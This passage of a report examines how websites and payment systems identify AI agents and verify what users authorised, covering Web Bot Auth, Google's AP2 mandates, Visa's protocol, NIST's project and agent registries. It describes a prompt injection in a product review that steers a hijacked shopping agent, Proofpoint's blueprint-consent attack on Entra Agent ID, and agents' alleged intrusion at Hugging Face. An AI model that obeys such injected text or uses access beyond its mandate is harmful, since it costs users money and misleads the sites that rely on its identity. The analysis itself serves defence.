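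Their framework therefore combines the DID with the model's hash, a record of the agent's behaviour and a signed delegation from a human owner. The behaviour record is meant to reveal whether someone has secretly swapped the model. In one example, an agent is documented as responding in under 200 milliseconds but is measured at 220. Ramil and colleagues treat the mismatch as a warning sign but accept that an overloaded computer could also cause it. A website that acted on such small differences would probably turn away many honest agents.

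The DID itself shows only that the visitor holds a particular key. Ramil and colleagues assume that attackers can register valid DIDs and copy models at negligible cost, so a website that blocks one identifier may soon meet the same agent under another. The delegation is supposed to identify a responsible human, but that human's identifier can also be a simple DID. Unless a bank, government or other trusted body has linked that DID to a real person, a criminal can invent the owner. There may also be no operator to contact when something goes wrong, whereas in Chan's design the operator can look up the instance and stop it.

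### NIST's agent identity project

In February 2026, NIST proposed a project to show how organisations could use commercially available products to apply existing identity standards to their agents (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*). It asked the public what information an agent's identity should include, whether that information should last for one task or stay fixed, and how to link an agent to the person who authorised it.

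The suggested uses were office work, security analysis and software development, all inside organisations that can control their agents. The concept paper excludes identifying and managing access for "external agents from untrusted sources" from the "initial effort", although later stages could cover public-facing or individual agents. The initial effort therefore leaves out the problem facing an ordinary website. An employer can give each of its agents an account and monitor what it does, but a hotel booking site has no such control over a stranger's agent.

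NIST's blog post *Back to the Future*, published on 27 August and drawing on the public comments, came close to Chan's position. It recommends that each agent have its own identifier and credentials, tied to the user or system that operates it. Many people now share their own passwords with agents, so a company cannot tell from its records whether the person or the agent did something. The post also advises against long-lived access tokens of the kind the agents used against Hugging Face. In September, NIST (2026) finalised separate guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens.

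The August post acknowledges that consumers' agents are a harder problem. A company has "little to no control" over the identity of a customer's agent, and if the customer has shared a password, the company may be unable to tell the agent from the customer. FIDO, an industry standards body, is working on credentials that would link an agent to its user, but NIST says this work is in its early phases. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued the series on 27 October.

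Untrusted external agents still appear to be excluded as of early December 2026. The August post does not mention the exclusion. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), which announces a 10 November NIST talk, reports more than 600 formal responses to the concept paper but does not indicate a wider scope. It still calls the demonstration project "planned", so even the first stage, for organisations' own agents, had not yet produced a working example.

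## Signed web requests: Web Bot Auth

Web Bot Auth is a protocol for signing the requests that automated visitors send to websites, and several large companies already use it. It covers the case NIST left for later, in which a stranger's agent visits a website. By checking the signature, the site can learn which web domain vouches for the request, but not which user or running copy of the agent sent it. The protocol is therefore much less precise than the identifiers Chan proposed.

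Web Bot Auth takes most of its cryptography from HTTP Message Signatures, an IETF standard from February 2024 for signing chosen parts of a web request. It adds rules about which parts an agent must sign and where a website can find the key. Thibault Meunier of Cloudflare and Sandor Major of Google wrote the current draft, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026).

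### How a signed request works

Suppose the operator of the travel assistant in the Porto example owns the domain travel.example. Signing works as follows:

1. The operator generates a key pair and keeps the private key on the servers that run its agents.
2. It publishes the public key in a small file, the key directory. The file's location is the same on every domain, `/.well-known/http-message-signatures-directory`, so a website that knows the domain can find the key.
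3. Each time the agent requests a page, its software signs chosen parts of the request and adds three headers, which are labelled lines of text sent along with it. One of them, Signature-Agent, names the operator's domain.
4. The website fetches the directory from that domain over an encrypted connection, finds the right key, and checks the signature and its expiry time. It then keeps a copy of the directory for later visits.

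A request from the travel assistant to a hotel site might look like this, with the long codes shortened and the "https" prefix left off the operator's address:

```
GET /porto/rooms HTTP/1.1
Host: hotels.example
Signature-Agent: sig1="travel.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@authority" "@method" "@path"
    "signature-agent";key="sig1");
    created=1773000000;expires=1773000060;
    keyid="k7Qd...";tag="web-bot-auth"
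Signature: sig1=:mX4c...:
```

| Part of the request | Meaning |
|---|---|
| GET /porto/rooms | The agent wants to read this page. |
| Host | The website it is visiting. |
| Signature-Agent | The domain where the website can find the operator's public key. |
| Signature-Input, in brackets | The parts the signature covers: the website's name, the type of request (GET), the page and the Signature-Agent entry. |
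| created, expires | When the signature starts and stops being valid, in seconds since the start of 1970. This one lasts from 20:00 to 20:01 UTC on 8 March 2026. |
| keyid | A short code calculated from the public key, which picks out one key in the directory. |
| tag | A label marking this as a Web Bot Auth signature. |
| Signature | The digital signature itself. |

A request can carry more than one signature, so the label "sig1" ties the three headers together. An agent must sign the Signature-Agent entry and either the website's name or the full address of the page. The example also signs the type of request and the page separately, which is optional.

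Meunier and Major require websites to store each key together with the address that published it, and to accept the key only for that address. Otherwise, a criminal could publish a key at crook.example, sign a request with it and write travel.example in the Signature-Agent header. A hotel site that kept everyone's keys in a single list would recognise the key, find the signature valid and blame the travel company for whatever happened next. The company could do nothing about it, because the site would never have looked at the company's directory.

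### Copied signatures

Anyone who sees a signature can copy it. Ordinary web encryption hides it from outsiders, but the website that receives it can read it, and so can any company that handles the site's traffic.

The signed parts limit how a copied signature can be reused. The signature in the example covers the name hotels.example, so a dishonest hotel site could not use it to pose as the travel assistant to a bank. It also expires after a minute. Meunier and Major recommend a lifetime of no more than 24 hours. Rijo (2026) reports in *Explaining Web Bot Auth* that Cloudflare suggests about one minute because it does not check whether it has seen a signature before.

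A copied signature can still do damage on the site it was made for until it expires. If it covers only the site's name, it works for any page and any type of request there. A signature that covers the page does not protect the contents of a form unless the agent also signs a short code calculated from those contents. Without that code, someone who copied a signed booking for one room could change it to 40 rooms and send it again within the minute. Meunier and Major left this protection optional because most automated requests only fetch a page and have no contents to protect.

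A website that wants stronger protection can refuse a request and ask for a new signature containing a nonce, a value that works only once. It then has to record every nonce it has accepted and share the list across its servers, or a thief could use the same signature on two of them.

### Replaced and stolen keys

To change keys, the operator publishes the new key beside the old one and removes the old one later. Websites recognise the operator by the address of its directory, so the operator keeps its reputation when its keys change.

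A stolen key is more serious than a copied signature, because the thief can sign new requests in the operator's name. The protocol has no way to cancel a key immediately, so the operator can only delete it from the directory and wait for websites to replace their saved copies. The sample directory in the draft lets sites keep a copy for 24 hours, so a thief could keep using the key for up to a day after the operator deletes it.

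An operator that took the whole directory offline would make matters worse. Websites that cannot reach a directory must keep their last copy of it, including the stolen key. Meunier and Major included this rule because otherwise a brief server failure would cancel an honest operator's keys everywhere at once.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed the covered parts of the request, and that whoever controls the domain vouches for that key. Meunier and Major write that the signature does not show "whether the Agent is benign, or whether the request is authorized".

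A valid signature also does not prove that the domain belongs to a reputable company. A fraudster can buy a domain, publish a key and sign every request correctly, then buy another domain if sites block the first. Meunier and Major do not try to prevent this, since they designed the protocol for honest operators that want websites to recognise them.

A signature also doesn't identify the user. In the Porto example, travel.example would appear on all 40 bookings, but also on the bookings of the assistant's other customers. The hotel site could complain to the right company, but it could not block one agent without blocking the rest. The problem is worse when many businesses share a signing service. According to Rijo's September explainer, Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, which runs agents for other companies, signs their browser traffic with the service's own key, although Amazon plans to give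 customers separate keys.

Cloudflare's *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)* (2026), published in November, describes this problem, in which websites see the intermediary but not the user. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) reports that sites can now use a "Hashed User ID" to act against a single account behind a shared agent. An operator could also put an identifier such as 7f3a in an extra signed header, which the protocol allows. The hotel site would still need to know what the identifier meant, and the draft does not define one.

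Signed requests also omit the user's instructions. Meunier and Major give the example of Alice, whose agent uses a remote browser supplied by another company. The agent and the browser each sign the request. A website can confirm both signatures and see that the browser passed on a request carrying the agent's signature, but it cannot tell whether the agent authorised the browser to act for it or what Alice asked for. Visa, Mastercard and other companies are building payment protocols on top of signed requests to supply some of this information.

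Finally, a signature does not show whether an agent is behaving properly, because a hijacked agent's signatures remain valid. *Intent, Not Identity* (Reyzelman, 2026) compares identity checks to learning who is knocking without learning whether to open the door.

Signing requests gives a company a name that others cannot easily fake. A site can then limit, log or block requests from travel.example and be fairly confident that it is not punishing the company for an impostor's behaviour.

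### Requests without a signature

Most web requests are unsigned, and Meunier and Major argue that a site can't infer anything from a missing signature. The visitor may be a person, a harmless agent whose operator has never heard of the protocol, or a criminal.

An operator that has adopted signing may not sign every request. Google, which calls its signing experimental, signs only some of the requests from Google-Agent, the name its browsing agents use, so an unsigned request under that name could be genuine. Google advises sites to keep checking network addresses and the domain names registered for them, and to use signatures as additional evidence. If an operator promised to sign every request, a site could reasonably treat an unsigned request in that operator's name as fake, but the promise would not help the site identify unsigned visitors that gave no name.

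A missing signature is also different from one that fails. Meunier and Major call a signature invalid if, for example, it has expired or does not match the request, and unverified if the site cannot get enough information to check it, perhaps because the operator's directory is offline. They advise sites to treat an unverified signature as one clue among several while the protocol is new, and to fall back on their usual bot checks.

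### From proposal to working-group draft

Cloudflare announced the proposal on 15 May 2025, arguing that websites should stop using network addresses to identify bots. Meunier had already begun submitting drafts to the IETF. Without waiting for a standard, Cloudflare began accepting signatures on 1 July 2025 in its Verified Bots programme, through which it vouches for known bots to its customers. In August it added a category for agents that act for individual users.

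The IETF held an exploratory meeting in Madrid in July 2025 and approved a working group on 23 October. The group's charter, published on the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* page, covers search crawlers and web archivers as well as AI agents. It rules out identifying the end user, tracking bots' reputations and finding ways to tell people from bots that do not take part, so the group has no mandate to solve the problem of undeclared agents.

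The group missed all three deadlines in its charter. Its specifications for signing requests and for conveying further information about a bot were due at the Internet Engineering Steering Group, which approves IETF standards, by the end of April 2026. A guide to running the system was due by the end of August.

The group's members had not yet agreed on what the problem was. At their meeting in Montréal in November 2025, several participants objected to the documents and asked for a clearer explanation of their purpose, according to the IETF (2025) minutes. The chairs dropped the detailed presentations and went back to discussing the background. David Schinazi, one of the chairs, conceded that they had perhaps "jumped the gun" and that many people in the room disagreed with the charter. In April 2026, when the specifications were due, the longest slot on an IETF (2026) agenda for an interim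 meeting was still for use cases.

The working group adopted Meunier and Major's draft on 1 September 2026. The group is now responsible for the text, but the draft is not yet a standard and may change considerably. Earlier versions, for instance, used the key itself as the agent's identity, while the current one uses the address of the directory. The format of the Signature-Agent header has also changed, and some agents still send the old form. The draft expires on 5 March 2027 unless the group replaces it first.

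### Who signs and who checks

Staufer and colleagues found that only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests among the 30 agents they studied. Amazon's AgentCore also signs its browser traffic. Google added Google-Agent to its public list of crawlers in March 2026 and published instructions for checking its signatures in May.

Meta appears to be the latest company to sign its requests. Rijo (2026) reports in *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* that Jérôme Segura, who leads threat research at DataDome, noticed that Meta had begun signing some requests around 12 October. The signed requests came from at least two sources, the Muse personal agent and a search crawler called Meta-WebIndexer. Meta had made no announcement, and at the end of October its public documentation did not mention signatures. Segura inferred from the traffic that the company was running a test.

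Meta's choices matter a good deal for overall adoption because Muse alone sends most of the AI agent requests that one security company observes (Southern, 2026, *Meta's Muse Now Sends Most AI Agent Requests One Security Firm Sees*). Segura saw only a "relatively small number" of signed requests from Meta, though he gave no percentage, and said that sites still needed fingerprinting to catch the rest. No one seems to have published a measurement of how much of all agent traffic is signed.

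Cloudflare checks signatures across its network, and DataDome checks Meta's signatures for its own customers. The web-hosting company Vercel, the online shopping platform Shopify and the login provider Stytch also support the protocol.

Websites can check signatures themselves, but a company that already handles their traffic can fetch a directory once and use it for thousands of sites. It may also be better prepared for abuse. Checking a signature means fetching a file from an address a stranger supplies, and an attacker could supply the address of a machine inside the site's own network or of a file large enough to overload the server. Meunier and Major advise sites to block internal addresses and limit the file's size and the time spent fetching it.

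### The dispute over gatekeepers

Publishing a key is easy, but someone still has to decide which operators to trust. If most websites leave that decision to a few intermediaries, those companies could control which agents can use much of the web.

Cloudflare is the obvious candidate. One of its employees co-wrote the draft, and a large share of the web depends on its network. It also requires operators to register their key directories before it counts their traffic as verified. On the day it began accepting signatures in its Verified Bots programme, it opened a trial of a service that lets sites charge crawlers for access. Rijo points out that the timing was deliberate, since a site has to identify a crawler before it can charge it.

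In Montréal, Daniel Gillmor argued that the contest between websites and evasive bots might continue whether or not anyone signed requests, in which case the protocol's main effect would be a "fast lane for well-resourced providers". Alissa Cooper expected commercial companies to do well regardless and wanted the group to concentrate on honest independent operators with few resources. Cooper also doubted that a bot's identity was a good substitute for evidence about its behaviour. Mark Nottingham, who had presented the case for the work in Madrid on Cloudflare's behalf, acknowledged a risk of centralisation because bots' reputations build up over time. A new bot would start without a reputation even if its signature were valid.

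Some objections would apply even if every operator had the same resources. Gillmor imagined Consumer Reports, the American product-testing organisation, running a bot to check the prices a shop offers to anonymous customers. If the bot had to identify itself, the shop could show it different prices or turn it away. Eric Rescorla was more worried about people, and said the group should protect anonymous browsing and look for ways to shield sites from heavy traffic without singling out particular bots.

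Meunier accepted in Montréal that the proposal had jumped to a solution, but said that its supporters also wanted bots to have fair access to the internet. In the draft, Meunier and Major argue that the existing methods already favour large companies. A block of dedicated network addresses is expensive and takes specialist knowledge to manage, and an operator can arrange a shared password with only a few chosen partners. With Web Bot Auth, an operator can publish a key without asking permission or contacting a site in advance. The operator doesn't need its own domain, because the protocol also accepts keys published at an ordinary page address on someone else's domain. Meunier and Major add that the protocol gives sites no grounds for treating unsigned visitors differently.

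The working group has also promised to guard against this danger. Its charter tells members to avoid "architectural bottlenecks", and an earlier *DRAFT Charter* warned against creating new "choke points" around bot identity. However, the charter leaves the effects on the web's openness to the operational guide, one of the group's unfinished documents.

Meunier and Major have a good answer to the objection that the protocol itself requires a gatekeeper, but not to the worry about how companies will use it. They let websites decide how to treat signed and unsigned requests, so an intermediary could comply fully with the draft and still admit only the operators on its own list. Cloudflare already requires registration, which the draft does not. Chen and colleagues conclude from their measurements that what an agent can reach depends on how intermediaries enforce the rules.

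Small operators also face a privacy risk that large ones do not. Meunier and Major warn that a key tied to one person makes that person easy to track, and suggest using keys that represent a company or a role. This is easy for Google, whose signature covers many users. A person who runs a single agent from a personal domain would be recognisable at every site the agent visited. Changing domains would prevent the tracking, but the agent would lose any good reputation it had earned.

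Rescorla and Barnes have proposed an alternative, Anonymous Bot Authentication, which would let a site separate wanted from unwanted traffic and limit the number of requests without linking any request to a particular sender. This would suit the Consumer Reports bot better, but a hotel with 40 false bookings would presumably have no operator to complain to. The working group gave each proposal 40 minutes at its July 2026 meeting and adopted the signature draft six weeks later.

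## Proof of what a user has authorised

A booking site can use a signature from travel.example to identify the company behind an agent, but not to check whether the customer wanted one room or 40. Online shops have the same problem, and can lose money if a customer disputes the card payment for goods they never wanted. Payment companies are therefore working on ways for an agent to carry proof of its instructions.

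### Authenticated delegation

People already give software limited authority. Someone who wants a calendar app to show their flights can log in to the airline and approve the request without giving the app their password. The app then receives a token that only lets it read bookings. The usual standard for this is OAuth 2.0. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending OAuth 2.0 and the login standard OpenID Connect to AI agents.

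They call the result authenticated delegation. A shop should be able to verify that its visitor is an AI agent, that the agent acts for a particular person, and that this person allowed the specific action. The agent would carry one token identifying the user, issued by a login provider such as Google, and another describing the agent, which could include an identifier like the one Chan proposed. The user would also sign a delegation token, which refers to the other two and states what the agent may do and when the permission ends.

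The hard part is writing down what the agent may do. Ordinary software can check whether an agent has kept to a spending limit or a list of permitted accounts, but not whether it has obeyed "find me a nice hotel". South and colleagues recommend enforcing limits that software can check and treating the user's wording as guidance. A language model could translate the wording into formal rules for the user to approve. But the user might miss a mistake in the translation, and people who see too many permission requests start approving them without reading them.

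The design also reduces privacy, because the login provider would take part in every check and could track a person's agents from one service to the next.

### Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol

Visa launched its Trusted Agent Protocol, which uses signed web requests, in October 2025. A shop, or the company that handles its traffic, checks each signature against Visa's registry of approved agents, according to VentureBeat.

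Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol* (2025) explains that each signature works once, for one page of one shop, and for either browsing or paying. The stablecoin company Eco lists the labels for these two uses as "agent-browser-auth" and "agent-payer-auth". A shop can so let an agent compare prices freely and apply stricter checks when the agent tries to pay. If the customer consents, the agent can also pass on an email address, a loyalty number or a reference to a saved card.

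According to Visa, the signature lets a shop verify that the agent has the user's permission. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* describes a narrower check, in which the shop rebuilds the signed text from the request and tests it with the agent's public key. This proves only that an approved agent asked to pay. Neither document mentions a spending limit signed by the user, so if an agent misread $200 as $2,000, its signature would presumably still be valid. Visa or the card's issuer could apply its own limit when processing the payment.

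### A purchase with a $200 limit

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) puts the user's limits into signed records called mandates. More than 60 firms, including Mastercard and PayPal, supported its launch, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. The standards body FIDO has since taken over its development.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the specification released in April 2026, defines two kinds of mandate. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and from whom, and goes to the shop. A payment mandate covers how much the agent may pay, and goes to the wallet company that holds the user's card details and to the businesses that process the payment. Each mandate is "open" while it only sets limits and "closed" once it applies to a particular purchase.

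The sample records in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* are for a pair of limited-edition gold sneakers with a limit of $200. If the user leaves the agent to finish the job alone, the purchase works like this:

1. The agent drafts an open checkout mandate for one pair from one shop, and an open payment mandate for up to $200.
2. A screen controlled by ordinary software, with no language model involved, shows the user both drafts. The user approves them, perhaps with a fingerprint, and the software signs them. They contain the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them, and they expire after an hour.
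3. The agent fills a basket, and the shop sends back a signed offer of one pair for $199.
4. The agent signs a closed mandate of each kind. Both contain a short code calculated from the shop's offer, which ties them to that offer.
5. The wallet company checks the signatures, compares $199 with the $200 limit, and issues a payment token for this purchase.
6. The agent gives the shop the token and the checkout mandates. The shop checks that the user approved this item, this quantity and this seller, then asks its payment processor to take the money.
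7. The processor checks that the payment belongs to this offer. The shop and the processor each return a signed receipt.

The wallet company checks the $200 limit, so the shop does not need to check it or learn how much the user was willing to pay.

Suppose the price has risen to $219 by the time the agent reaches the checkout. The wallet company must refuse and send the agent a signed receipt containing an error. Without a token the sale cannot go through. The agent can look for a lower price before the hour is up, or ask the user to approve a higher limit. Other departures from the user's instructions fail in similar ways:

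| What the agent attempts | Who refuses | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Paying $219 | The wallet company | The amount is over the limit. |
| Buying two pairs in one order | The shop | The user approved one. |
| Paying a different shop | The wallet company | The user did not approve that seller. |
| Changing the limit to $250 | The wallet company | The user's signature no longer matches. |
| Using the approval for another basket | The shop | The code does not match the new offer. |

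These checks depend on the signature representing the user's consent. AP2 offers two ways to establish this. A bank or another outside body can issue the user a credential for signing mandates. Alternatively, the company behind the agent can show the user the mandate and sign it itself. Shops would then need to decide which companies to trust, because a dishonest one could sign mandates that no user had seen.

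### Hijacked agents with valid authority

AP2's documentation assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, and tells developers to treat every agent as a potential attacker. A hijacked shopping agent still has its key and the mandates its user signed. If the user has approved five styles of sneaker from three shops, with a $200 limit, a hidden instruction in a product review could steer the agent to the worst choice on the list, and every check would still pass. The user would overpay, but only for shoes they had approved, and would lose at most $200.

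That protection can fail because the agent drafts the mandates and the user may approve them without reading them. A hijacked agent could, for example, request a limit of $2,000.

The other problem is that an agent could repeat a purchase. The $200 limit applies to each payment, and the agent's software is supposed to prevent a second purchase under the same mandate unless the first was rejected. AP2 allows wallet companies and payment processors to reject duplicates but does not require them to. If the agent's software failed and nobody else checked for duplicates, the agent could buy the same $199 sneakers repeatedly. A user who wants repeat purchases can set a total budget, but someone then has to keep a running total.

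The Porto bookings would have exposed this weakness. The agent made 40 reservations, and each could have matched a mandate for one room. Since the rooms were payable on arrival, no wallet company would have had a payment to refuse. The booking site would have had to notice that it had received the same mandate 40 times.

### When one agent hands work to another

Authority becomes harder to track if the agent that receives it passes on part of the job. Suppose a user gives a travel assistant €600 for a trip, and the assistant asks one agent to book the flight and another to book the hotel. If it gives each agent the full limit, together they can spend €1,200. If it gives them €300 each, the flight agent must refuse a €350 ticket even when the hotel costs only €200. To enforce the €600 limit, the two agents' wallet companies would have to share a running total.

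The agents may also belong to organisations with different systems. South and colleagues describe a project-management agent, Alice, that asks an accounting agent, Bob, for financial data. Alice passes on the user's restrictions in plain English. Bob turns them into precise permissions for its own system, such as read-only access to two columns of a list of transactions, and sends these back for approval.

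Either the user or Alice can give the approval. If the user approves every step, delegation saves little time, but if Alice does, a hijacked Alice can approve more than the user intended. The user also has to rely on Bob's organisation to enforce the restrictions, which South and colleagues identify as a critical point of failure. The current version of AP2 does not cover passing mandates between shopping agents.

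### Know Your Agent

Many agents will arrive with no mandate, and some will be indistinguishable from their users. Loosemore (2026) argues in *Know Your Agent*, a briefing published on 10 August by the consultancy Public Digital, that services should prepare for these agents as well as for those that identify themselves.

The name adapts "know your customer", the identity checks that banks carry out. In Loosemore's version, when an agent offers evidence of who runs it and what its user allowed, the service should check the evidence and keep a record. Before any action with serious consequences, the service should also limit the action, whether or not it has seen evidence. It can cap the amount, ask the person to confirm, send a receipt and provide a way to undo the result.

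An energy company, for example, could let any logged-in visitor compare tariffs. It could send a confirmation request to the customer's phone before changing their contract, and email a receipt with a link to cancel afterwards. It would not need to know whether the customer or an agent was using the site. The same steps would help against a thief with the customer's password.

One of the briefing's diagrams has the rule "No signature, no entry", which is stricter than the text. This rule would turn away harmless unsigned agents and miss any that the service mistook for people. The approach in the text is more practical because it doesn't depend on spotting agents.

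Card companies put more weight on identification. According to Birch (2026) in *Trust Me, I'm an Agent*, Mastercard's position is that only registered agents can transact. Registration gives a shop someone to complain to and lets the card company exclude an operator after repeated fraud. Birch objects that registration doesn't provide portable, legally recognised proof of whom the agent represents or what that person authorised. Mastercard is working on a separate system, Verifiable Intent, to trace an agent's actions back to the consumer's permission. Registration also does little about an agent that types a card number into an ordinary checkout page, where it may look like the cardholder.

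Limits on actions have drawbacks. Honest customers have to answer the extra questions too, and may stop reading them. A confirmation that appears in the browser the agent is using is of little use, because the agent can click it. Some actions, such as reading a medical record, cannot be undone. A limit on each account is a weak defence against a criminal with a thousand accounts, and finding the person behind them requires some form of identification.

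Even so, a service should probably start with limits, since they work without the agent's cooperation. It could then offer higher limits or fewer interruptions to agents that prove their authority. This would give honest operators a reason to identify their agents without shutting out people whose agents can't provide that proof.

Loosemore is unsure whether methods used for payments will suit benefits, health or housing. A spending limit is a single number, but it is much less obvious how to limit an agent that appeals against a benefits decision. Agents can also cause problems while acting within their authority. In one Dutch municipality, objections to property-tax valuations rose by 400% after a company launched an AI service for filing them. Checking that each resident had authorised their objection would not have reduced the number of objections.

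### Use in late 2026

People already buy things through agents. Birch reports that Meta said shopping was the most common use of its Muse agent, with an average purchase of more than $200. Visa announced live agent transactions in Europe in July with more than 30 card issuers and merchants, and Mastercard says all its European issuers can now handle agent payments. These figures do not separate purchases backed by a signed mandate from those where an agent just used a saved card.

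Businesses are testing stronger proof on narrower tasks. *Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud* (Daly, 2026) describes a live pilot in which agents pay invoices that the buyer has already approved. Billtrust, which handles the supplier's side, uses Visa's protocol to recognise the agent, and the payments company BILL completes the transfer. In a separate test, Hyundai Card, a South Korean card company, had an agent manage a euro account at Kinexys, J.P. Morgan's blockchain unit. The agent could request currency trades under a signed mandate. Kinexys checked each request against the mandate, and its own agent could then carry out the trade, pass it to a person or refuse it.

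Daly thinks these pilots are far from letting agents choose suppliers, negotiate and pay on their own. Existing fraud checks are another obstacle. Lev Brodsky, chief technology officer of the payments company FinteqHub, told Daly that these checks treat a purchase from a cloud server at 3 a.m. as suspicious, although it is routine for an agent. Brodsky expects agent payments to require prior human approval until fraud systems can check an agent's authority.

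Governments have also taken an interest. In August, Hong Kong started testing ways to identify agents in payments, according to PYMNTS's *Hong Kong Tests ‘Know Your Agent’ Controls in Payment Workflows* (2026). GoCardless's *The government has a clear action plan for agentic commerce* reports that the British government plans to consult on rules for agent payments, including who is legally liable when an agent makes a transaction.

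## Registers of agents

An agent registry is a list that links agents or their operators to keys, descriptions or responsible parties. Websites can use it to look up unfamiliar agents. Visa checks agents against its own registry, and Mastercard wants only registered agents to make payments. A registry's usefulness depends on who can add entries, what, if anything, is checked first, who can read the list and how entries are removed.

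Registers differ on all of these points. In an open directory, operators publish descriptions of their own agents. A company register covers the agents that work inside one organisation. Under compulsory registration, an agent would need an entry before it could do any significant business. The table compares an example of each: the proposed Signature Agent Card, Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, and a legal proposal, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA).

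| | Signature Agent Card | Entra Agent ID | AULA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who enters an agent | Its operator, or a website that keeps its own list | The company, or an outside supplier whose template the company has approved | The person or company that answers for it in law |
| What the check covers | The format of the entry and any signatures | Whether the creator has permission to create agents | The legal identity of the responsible party, and whether the running agent matches its entry |
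| Who can look it up | Anyone, unless the list's owner restricts access | The company's administrators | Anyone, by agent but not by owner's name |
| How an entry ends | The list's owner deletes it | An administrator disables it | The responsible party or an authority revokes it, and other participants then refuse the agent |

### Open directories

A website can use a valid Web Bot Auth signature to find the operator's public key, but it learns little else about the agent. In June 2026, *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) proposed adding a Signature Agent Card, a short file in which the operator describes its agent. The proposal, written by employees of Cloudflare and Amazon, is an IETF draft and may still change.

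The travel assistant's card could give its name, an email address for complaints and the location of its public key. It could also show whether a user starts each visit or the agent scans the web by itself, which robots.txt rules it follows, and how many requests per second a site should expect. Nearly all the fields are optional, and a card with only one of them can be valid.

A registry in this scheme is a list of web addresses that lead to cards. Anyone can publish one, for instance as a file on GitHub, and can make it public or limit it to chosen readers. An operator can also send its card directly to a website, which can add the card to its own list.

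Software can confirm that a card names the address it came from and that any signatures on it are valid, but nobody has to confirm that the description is true. A criminal could present an agent that tests stolen passwords as a price-comparison tool, and the card would pass both checks. Guerreiro and colleagues also warn that malicious operators may claim details that belong to someone else. Checking signatures can expose such impersonation.

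To remove an agent, the list's owner deletes its entry. Websites receive the change when they next download the list, or sooner if the owner sends them a signed notice. The deletion affects only that list, so the operator's card stays online, its signatures remain valid, and other lists may still include the agent.

The draft also proposes a registry at the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA), which maintains the official names and numbers that internet standards rely on. This registry would define the field names a card can use, such as "purpose" and "trigger", so that different programs read a card in the same way. It would not contain any agents.

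The Agent Name Service (ANS) is one of several proposals to list agents in the domain name system (DNS), which turns names such as example.com into network addresses. According to Domain Brief's *Ein halbes Dutzend Vorschläge will KI-Agenten ins Adressbuch des Internets schreiben*, the domain seller GoDaddy is working on ANS, and a second draft has replaced the original. The Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects, planned in June to take on the service.

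The rival schemes address different parts of the problem. Verisign, which runs the .com domain, wants new DNS records that would help people find an agent and learn what it can do. Identity Digital, another domain company, proposes a lasting identity tied to a responsible party, which people could still trace after the agent's keys or the domain's owner changed. Groundmark, a project led by the former head of the domain company Tucows, would have an identity service confirm who the operator is and disclose how it checked. The disclosure would be useful because "confirmed" could mean anything from a click on an emailed link to an inspection of company records.

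The IETF held a special session on these ideas in Vienna in July, but Domain Brief reports that the session had not yet led to a working group. Several of the schemes come from companies that sell or manage domain names and would profit if every agent needed one, which CircleID's *Every Agent Needs a Name* raises as a concern.

### Microsoft's register for companies

Companies use Microsoft Entra to manage staff accounts and control what each account can open. Entra Agent ID extends the system to AI agents. Its central feature is the blueprint, which Microsoft describes as a template for creating agent identities. A company might make one blueprint for agents that check expenses, then use it to create a separate identity for each department's agent.

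Each agent gets its own identity, as NIST recommends, and the company can deny access to any agent without one. If an agent misbehaves, an administrator can disable its identity. That ends its access to the company's systems, although the program may keep running on a supplier's computers. An outside website cannot consult the register.

Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) advises companies to find out which agents exist, who controls each one, how it logs in and what it can reach. Control is a particular problem when an outside supplier owns the blueprint from which an agent's identity is made. Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026) explains that an attacker who can add a login credential to a blueprint gains access to every agent identity made from it, in every organisation that uses it. The agents' entries in a register could look the same as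 before.

An attacker may also be able to add agents to the register by asking an employee for approval. Proofpoint's *BluePhishing* (November 2026) describes an attack in which someone at the target company approves a blueprint that the attacker controls. The attacker doesn't need a password, and the approval page is Microsoft's own, so an employee who has learned to spot fake login pages would find nothing wrong. According to Antipov's *250 агентов в облаке, и все с чужими правами* (2026), a single approval could let the attacker create up to 250 agent identities in the company's cloud. An ordinary employee can grant only their own level of access, while an administrator can approve access for the whole organisation.

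Proofpoint showed this in a test and warned Microsoft before publishing. There is no evidence that criminals have used it. Proofpoint attributes the weakness to the design of Agent ID, which closely follows Microsoft's older system for connecting applications and can be abused in many of the same ways.

In a real attack, the company would have consented to the agents and they would have authentic entries in the register, so a colleague who looked one up would find a valid identity. The entry might not show everything the agent could do. In Proofpoint's tests, some of the permissions that agents inherited from the blueprint did not appear in Entra. A registered name shows only that someone followed the procedure for getting one, so a registered agent may still be unsafe.

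Companies can reduce the risk by limiting who may approve outside blueprints. Datadog Security Labs also recommends reviewing the agents created from those blueprints and what those agents can access. Antipov reports that Microsoft planned to let ordinary users create blueprints by default from November 2026, which may have made this harder.

### Compulsory registration under AULA

In *Law at the Speed of AI* (November 2026), Blycha, Myint and colleagues propose mandatory registration for every agent that does anything of consequence. They argue that existing protocols can show that an agent exists and has technical permission to act, but not which person or company is legally responsible for it. Companies and cars already have to be registered, which does not prevent every fraud or accident but gives victims someone to pursue.

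Some see California's lawsuit against OpenAI as a test of whether existing law can hold AI companies to account. The state sued on 16 November over several alleged cyberattacks, including the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI had identified itself in that case, so California did not need a register to know whom to sue. A register would be more useful against an operator that stayed silent, if it had registered.

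AULA would work roughly like this:

1. The responsible person or company registers the agent, preferably when creating it. A national digital identity could confirm who they are. The registrar does not accept an agent whose ownership is unclear.
2. They write a mandate setting out what the agent may do, when it must ask for approval and when it loses its authority. Some of the mandate is in ordinary legal language and some is in rules that software can check.
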